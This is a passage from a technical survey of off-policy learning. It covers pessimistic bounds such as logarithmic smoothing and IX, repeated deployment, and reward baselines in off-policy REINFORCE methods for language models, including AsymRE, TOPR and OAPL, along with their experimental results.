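Most of the improvement comes from using the asymmetry at all. With about 1,000 records, the IX bound is as tight as the variance-based bound is with somewhere between 4,000 and 8,000. Logarithmic smoothing improves only slightly on IX, but it was again the tightest overall across about 500 combinations of dataset, noise level and policy. These tests suit λ = 1/√n better than the advertising example does, because good policies in them earn rewards most of the time.

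The second test compared ways of choosing among four policies: the faulty logging policy, an ideal policy, and two policies trained on logged data by minimising IPS or SNIPS. It covered 11 datasets with ten random seeds each, or 110 cases. Selecting by the plain IPS or SNIPS estimate sometimes picked a policy worse than the logging policy, which never happened when selecting by a pessimistic bound. Logarithmic smoothing found the best policy about as often as SNIPS did, and more often than the other pessimistic bounds, which were too conservative.

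To test policy learning, Sakhi and colleagues ran 200 cases, using four datasets, five logging policies for each and ten seeds. They measured improvement as a share of the distance between the logging policy's risk and a perfect risk of −1. Minimising the LS-LIN bound guaranteed 26.3% of that distance on average, and the learned policies achieved 36.8%. For a logging policy that earns a reward half the time, those shares would correspond to a guaranteed reward rate of 63% and an actual rate of 68%. The LS-LIN guarantee was clearly better than those of the rival PAC-Bayesian bounds, but policies learned with the IX bound performed about equally well.

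### Repeated deployment

After learning a policy from one log, companies usually deploy it, collect more records and train again. A bound for a single log doesn't cover this, because the later records come from policies that depend on the earlier records.

*Sequential Off-Policy Learning with Logarithmic Smoothing* (Haddouche and Sakhi, 2026) extends the bound to every round of such a process at once. Each record keeps the propensity under the policy that produced it, and the margin shrinks with the total number of records. The proof replaces Markov's inequality with Ville's inequality, which limits the chance that a running product of this kind ever becomes large.

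They also found that, with the original estimator, the term that limits the learning rate does not shrink to zero as the deployed policies approach the best one, even if the logging policy is already optimal. Their adjusted version estimates the difference between a new policy's risk and the average risk of the policies that collected the data. For a fixed rule, this amounts to replacing the weighted loss wδ with (w − 1)δ, which is zero when both the rule and the logging policy were certain to take the recorded action.

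The subtraction slightly weakens the one-sidedness. An action that the rule would not have taken has w = 0 and now contributes −δ, which is positive. But this contribution is at most 1, so the logarithm remains defined if λ is below 1. The adjusted method learns faster with repeated updates under two further conditions. Every policy in the class must give the best action some minimum probability, and the best action must be clearly better than the second best in a large enough share of contexts.

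Haddouche and Sakhi started from a uniform policy and split a fixed number of records among 1, 5, 10 or 100 updates. Choosing the correct label gave a reward with probability 0.8, and choosing any other label gave one with probability 0.2. The table gives the final risk, where lower is better.

| Updates | MNIST, original | MNIST, adjusted | CIFAR-100, original | CIFAR-100, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
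| 1 | −0.674 | −0.678 | −0.197 | −0.207 |
| 5 | −0.758 | −0.766 | −0.344 | −0.380 |
| 10 | −0.782 | −0.791 | −0.406 | −0.455 |
| 100 | −0.781 | −0.789 | −0.508 | −0.558 |

With these reward probabilities, the best possible risk is −0.8, and uniform guessing among 100 classes gives −0.206. On CIFAR-100, a single update from a uniform log therefore did essentially no better than uniform guessing. Collecting the same number of records in 100 stages helped far more than adjusting the estimator did, because each new policy gathered more useful data.

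Both methods also beat SCRM, a sequential version of counterfactual risk minimisation, on four image datasets with ten updates. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the bound, because SCRM trained only on the latest batch and used batches that doubled in size, while the other two methods reused all earlier records.

### The objective or the weights

Papers that introduce a new way to adjust the weights usually also introduce a new bound, so their experiments change two things at once. Aouali's early results had this problem. Exponential smoothing with his bound beat a propensity floor with other authors' bounds. Unadjusted IPS with his bound did too when the logging policy was fairly good, which suggested that the weight adjustment might not be the main cause of the improvement.

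Aouali and colleagues addressed the problem with one PAC-Bayesian bound that applies to any weight adjustment. Its margin grows with the distance from the prior, the bias that the adjustment introduces, and the average square of the adjusted weights. Aouali's 2026 thesis uses this bound to separate the two factors. The logs come from image-classification data, and the reward is 1 for the right label. The logging policy learns from 5% of the training images. One parameter sets how strongly it follows what it learned, from 0, where it guesses uniformly, to 1, where it performs best.

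In the first experiment, all methods used the same importance weights, with a propensity floor of about 0.06, but each minimised a different PAC-Bayesian bound: the new one, London and Sandler's, or one of two from an earlier paper by Sakhi and others. Minimising the new bound produced better policies for most logging policies, but not for those close to uniform.

The second experiment kept the objective fixed and varied the weights, comparing the propensity floor, IX, exponential smoothing and the harmonic correction on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, with many settings of each between 0 and 1. Some of the logging policies were deliberately worse than uniform. When the learner optimised the bound directly, the first three performed about equally well and the harmonic correction improved less on the logging policy. A simpler objective, with small fixed coefficients on the three penalties, gave better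 policies overall. With that objective, exponential smoothing performed slightly better than the others and the harmonic correction again performed worst.

Aouali concludes that the choice of pessimistic objective matters more than the choice of weight adjustment. The formulas make this plausible. At their most extreme settings, the floor, IX and exponential smoothing still give a record more weight when the target policy is more likely to take the recorded action. At its most extreme setting, the harmonic correction gives every record a weight of 1 for any policy that might take the recorded action, so the estimate no longer helps to choose among such policies. Averaging over all settings therefore puts the harmonic correction at a disadvantage.

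Neither experiment includes the objectives that make the most of the asymmetry, such as logarithmic smoothing and the version of IX with no penalty that Gabbianelli and colleagues recommend. The common bound limits errors in both directions, and Aouali acknowledges that this can make it loose. The datasets in the second experiment have only ten classes. In the thesis's separate tests with up to a million actions, exponential smoothing did modestly better than other importance-weighted methods, but all of them did worse than objectives based on a weighted log-likelihood, which are easier to optimise.

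## Reward baselines when language models learn from old samples

Weighted log-likelihood objectives are also common in training large language models. A model writes an answer to a prompt. A program or a person then gives the answer a reward, and training makes well-rewarded answers more likely. The prompt is the context, the whole answer is the action and the model is the policy. The answers often come from an earlier version of the model, which is then the logging policy π₀.

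Engineers use old answers mainly to save time. Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, note that a reward can take minutes or hours if it depends on running code, browsing the web or asking people. Training only on the model's current answers means waiting for each batch and discarding it after one update. Lei, Cheng and Tao (2026), in *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio*, add that answers differ in length, so generating many at once leaves fewer processors idle. Even without a delay, according to Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026) in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, the software that generates answers and the software that trains the model can assign different probabilities to the same text when both use the same parameters.

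Importance weighting could correct for this in principle, but an answer's weight is the product of one ratio per token (a word or part of a word). Lei and colleagues note that answers often exceed 10,000 tokens. If the new model makes each of 10,000 tokens just 0.1% more likely than the old one did, the weight is about 22,000. Many methods therefore weight each token separately, cap the weights or use no weights.

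### What the baseline does without weights

The simplest method without weights is REINFORCE applied to old answers. Its average update is

E₀[ (r(y) − V) ∇log π(y) ]

where r(y) is the reward of answer y, V is the baseline, and E₀ is an average over answers from the older model. If the current model had written the answers, V would affect only the noise, as it does with importance weights under full support. With old answers and no weights, V also changes the average step. The average of ∇log π(y) over the older model's answers is the direction in which the new model imitates the older one. Lowering V by 0.1 therefore adds 0.1 times an imitation step, and raising V adds a push away from the older model. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) interprets a lowered baseline in this way.

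### Asymmetric REINFORCE

Arnal and colleagues call this update Asymmetric REINFORCE (AsymRE) when V is an adjustable setting. Their intuition is that a model learns more from another model's successes than from that model's failures, which the first model might never have produced. A low baseline puts more weight on the successes.

They analyse a single prompt with a finite set of answers, where training can adjust the probability of each answer separately. Let r̄ be the older model's average reward. If V is below r̄, training converges to

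π(y) = max{0, π₀(y)(r(y) − V) − t} / (r̄ − V)

where the constant t makes the probabilities sum to 1. The new policy is at least as good as the older one. If it then generates the answers for another round of training, and so on, the average reward keeps rising or stays level. It reaches the highest possible reward only if V is below a second threshold, which can be well below r̄.

For example, suppose the older model gives answers A, B and C with probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%, and their rewards are 0, 0.8 and 1. Its average reward is 0.42. The table shows the result of training to convergence.

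| Baseline | A | B | C | Average reward after one round | Rounds until C reaches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 27% | 57% | 16% | 0.62 | 26 |
| 0 | 0% | 76% | 24% | 0.85 | 17 |
| 0.2 | 0% | 86% | 14% | 0.83 | 16 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.80 | never |
| 0.42 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.80 | never |

The second threshold here is about 0.29. If the baseline V is above it, the first round eliminates C, the best answer, because the older model gave it so rarely. With a very low baseline, the model keeps C but learns slowly. If V exceeds r̄, the outcome depends on where training starts. With V = 0.9, a model that almost always gives A at the start can converge to A, whose reward is 0.

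Arnal and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation with 100 actions and an average reward of 0.54 under the logging policy. The final policy kept many actions when the baseline was below 0.54 but only one when it was 0.54 or higher. Over 40 rounds of 500 steps each, baselines of 0.525 and 0.54 led to worse policies than baselines of 0.5 or less.

They then trained two Llama models and a Qwen model, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on mathematics problems. A correct answer had a reward of 1 and a wrong one −1. The baseline was the average reward of eight answers to the same prompt plus a fixed offset, and the model that generated the answers was updated every 250 training steps. Accuracy on the training problems tended to improve as the offset rose towards 0 from below, with a weaker trend on test problems. At 0 or above, accuracy eventually collapsed. In a direct comparison on the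 8-billion-parameter Llama model, all seven runs with an offset of 0 collapsed, while runs with −0.1 were stable. Arnal and colleagues suggest an offset of about −0.1, but say that firm conclusions need larger experiments. (*Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) gives their recommendation as +0.01, which would raise the baseline.)

An offset of −0.1 can change the balance considerably on a hard problem. Suppose one of eight answers is correct, so the average reward is −0.75. With no offset, the correct answer has a weight of 1.75 and the seven wrong ones have −0.25 each, so the total push in each direction is 1.75. With the offset, the correct answer's weight rises to 1.85 and each wrong answer's becomes −0.15, which reduces the total push against wrong answers to 1.05. *Breaking the Curse of Repulsion* (2026) notes that, when there are only two reward values, AsymRE is closely related to scaling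 down the negative weights. One difference is that when all eight answers are wrong, AsymRE gives each a weight of +0.1 and so makes them all slightly more likely, whereas scaling would leave their weights at zero.

### How far the link to loss shifting goes

If the loss is minus the reward, lowering the baseline V reduces every shifted loss, just as the worst-case shift does. When V equals the lowest possible reward, no shifted loss is positive. But a reward multiplied by a log-probability is not an importance-weighted estimate of risk, so the 2015 upper bound does not apply to it.

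The difference is greatest for answers with negative weights. Suppose the older model gives a certain answer 20% of the time, and the answer's reward minus the baseline is −1. The table shows how much the average objective improves as the new model makes this answer less likely, with everything else held fixed.

| New probability of the answer | Gain with importance weights | Gain with log-probability |
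|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 0 |
| 2% | 0.180 | 0.46 |
| 0.2% | 0.198 | 0.92 |
| 0.002% | 0.200 | 1.84 |
| 0% | 0.200 | unlimited |

With importance weights, the answer contributes −π(y) to the objective, so avoiding it completely gains only 0.2. With log-probabilities, every tenfold reduction in π(y) gains another 0.46. The learner can keep improving its objective by making an already rare answer rarer, even though this hardly changes the expected reward. In *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) identify this unlimited gain as the reason unweighted REINFORCE eventually breaks down on old answers. In a language model, all answers depend on the same parameters, so endlessly lowering the probability of some answers can damage others.

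Log-probabilities do have a bound of their own, with a similar condition on the sign. For any positive number x, 1 + log x is at most x. Replacing the importance weight with 1 + log(π/π₀) therefore lowers the contribution of every answer whose shifted reward is positive. If no reward is below V, then

expected reward of π ≥ V + E₀[ (r − V)(1 + log(π/π₀)) ]

In the example with answers A, B and C, V = 0 satisfies this condition. For the policy after one round, whose true average reward is 0.85, the right-hand side is 0.71. This is above the older model's average reward of 0.42, so the bound shows an improvement. With V = 0.2, A has a negative shifted reward and the new policy never gives that answer, so the right-hand side is infinite and the inequality fails. The offset that Arnal and colleagues recommend also usually leaves wrong answers with negative weights. Their analysis of converged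 policies and their experiments support this offset, but neither bound covers it.

### Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE

Le Roux and colleagues remove the unlimited gain by changing the weights of negatively rewarded answers. Their method, TOPR, uses two rules:

- An answer with a positive reward has a weight of 1, as in ordinary training on good examples.
- An answer with a negative reward has an importance weight capped at 1, min{1, π(y)/π₀(y)}.

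If the new model gives a wrong answer a tenth as often as the older model did, the push against that answer also falls to a tenth. In the table above, the gain from avoiding the answer would again be at most 0.2. The push towards positively rewarded answers isn't tapered, because the model may need to recover a good answer that has become rare, and importance weights would make the push towards it very small. Le Roux and colleagues prove that TOPR's objective has an upper limit, and that any fixed minimum weight above zero for negatively rewarded answers would remove that limit.

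TOPR is still not a pessimistic bound. With rewards of 1 and −1 and no baseline, an answer that the older model never gives counts as 0, which is better than a wrong answer. A model can therefore improve its objective by replacing recorded wrong answers with unrecorded ones that are just as wrong.

One test of TOPR used GSM8K, a set of 7,473 training and 1,319 test problems in grade-school mathematics. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 generated 16 solutions to each training problem, and each method trained on them once. Unweighted REINFORCE improved at first and then collapsed, and by the end most of its solutions had no readable final answer. PPO, a widely used method that stops learning from answers whose probabilities have changed too much, made little progress. DPO, which learns from pairs of good and bad answers, did better but scored well below TOPR.

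Training on correct solutions alone was stable but substantially less accurate than TOPR. With rewards of 1 and −1, it is equivalent to using a baseline of −1, which corresponds to the worst-case shift. This shift prevented a collapse but also discarded the useful information in the wrong solutions.

Under the default settings, models trained with uncapped importance weights were as accurate as those trained with TOPR. Le Roux and colleagues then used a dataset with 60% wrong solutions and relaxed the limit on the size of each update. TOPR still improved on the original model, but with uncapped weights 31% of the trained model's reasoning was bad, compared with 12% for the original. TOPR also worked over several rounds of generating solutions and training on them. Keeping only one correct solution per problem and filling the rest of the dataset with wrong ones raised accuracy on GSM8K from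 75.4% to 79.6%.

### Baselines above the average

Le Roux and colleagues also varied TOPR's baseline, and their results point in the opposite direction from those for AsymRE. They describe a baseline c by the effective share of correct answers, which is the share of the total weight that correct answers carry before any taper. If a fraction p of the answers are correct, the effective share is

p(1 − c) / (1 + (1 − 2p)c)

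Setting the baseline c to the average reward, 2p − 1, always gives an effective share of 50%, and a lower baseline gives a larger share. On GSM8K, accuracy was highest with a share of 10% to 20% and fell markedly above 50%. The best baselines were therefore above the average reward. They were between 0.6 and 0.8 when half the recorded solutions were correct (average reward 0), and between about −0.4 and 0 when only 10% were correct (average reward −0.8).

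The taper probably explains much of the disagreement. A high baseline strengthens the push against wrong answers, and that push never fades unless the taper weakens it as those answers become rare. A learner with the taper can therefore use wrong answers more heavily. The two groups also used different training procedures, so the results don't isolate the taper's effect.

OAPL, a method from Ritter and colleagues, also trains stably without a below-average baseline. It computes the baseline from the rewards of several answers to the same prompt. Depending on a smoothing parameter, the baseline can lie anywhere from the average reward to the highest. OAPL then sets a target for how much the probability of each answer should change, and penalises the squared distance from that target. Suppose two of eight answers have a reward of 1 and the others 0. With the smoothing parameter at 1, the baseline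 is 0.36, compared with an average of 0.25. The target is to make each correct answer 1.9 times as likely as before and each wrong one 0.7 times as likely. Pushing a wrong answer's probability below its target makes the objective worse, so the policy can't keep improving the objective by avoiding wrong answers.

GRPO is a common method that compares each answer's reward with the average for the same prompt. OAPL outperformed a version of GRPO with importance weights on three sets of competition mathematics problems. In programming tests, a model trained with OAPL matched or outperformed one trained with GRPO while using about a third as many generated answers, even though those answers could come from a model 400 updates old.

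Arnal and colleagues found that AsymRE learned faster than GRPO and reached higher accuracy when the answers came from a model up to 250 steps old. A lowered baseline therefore seems useful when nothing else limits the push against wrong answers, but there are other ways to limit it, and some may be better.

### When the baseline is not free

In *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026) ask which updates leave the best policy unchanged, on average, when a different policy generated the answers. Without a penalty for moving away from a reference model, an update needs importance weights for whole answers to do this. AsymRE has no such weights, so it generally cannot reach the best policy from one fixed set of answers. In the example with V = 0, the model gives the best answer 24% of the time after the first round, and later rounds raise this share only because the improved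 model generates new answers.

With a Kullback–Leibler penalty, the importance weights are unnecessary, but the baseline must have one particular value at the best policy. Suppose a reference model gives two answers with equal probability, and their rewards are 1 and 0. With a penalty of strength 1, the best policy gives the first answer 73% of the time and the second 27%. The penalty subtracts log(π/π_ref) from each reward, where π_ref is the reference model's probability, which leaves 0.62 for both answers. If the baseline is also 0.62, subtracting it leaves zero for both answers, so the policy stays where it is, however often the older model gave each one. Any other baseline pulls the policy towards the older model or pushes it away. The average penalised reward for each prompt gives the right baseline, because all the penalised rewards are equal at the best policy.

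Cao and colleagues then show that lowering this baseline slightly can help when data are limited. Under some conditions on the set of policies, lowering it is equivalent to choosing the policy that does best under the most unfavourable reward model, with a penalty on reward models that fit the data poorly. The resulting guarantee compares the learned policy with any policy that the older model's answers cover well. Without the lower baseline, their guarantee requires those answers to cover every candidate policy. This links a lower baseline to pessimism more formally, but the link depends on the penalty, which the original AsymRE does not have.

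The offsets also differ in size. The theorem's offset is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of prompts, and is about 0.004 with 10,000 prompts and eight answers to each. Arnal and colleagues recommend an offset that would be 0.05 on a reward scale from 0 to 1, more than ten times as large. The theorem therefore supports the direction of their adjustment but not its size.

The baseline can move by different amounts for different answers. Zhou, Liu and Chen (2026), in *One Offset, Two Directions*, had a model propose several strategies for each mathematics problem and then write eight solutions using each one. They shifted the baseline for each strategy according to how far its average reward was from the overall average. These shifts cancel out across the solutions to a problem, so the experiment does not test the effect of lowering the baseline overall.

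Zhou and colleagues lowered the baseline for successful strategies and raised it for unsuccessful ones. Compared with the same training without shifts, this increased the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts by 3.8 percentage points for a Qwen model and 2.6 for an Olmo model. The opposite shifts increased it by 1.3 and 1.4 points. Randomly reassigning the shifts among strategies in the Qwen experiments gave worse results than using no shifts on all four tests.

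On single attempts, the better version scored lower than ordinary GRPO, which does not assign strategies. It averaged 23.3% on the Qwen model and 29.2% on the Olmo model, while ordinary GRPO averaged 23.5% and 31.2%.
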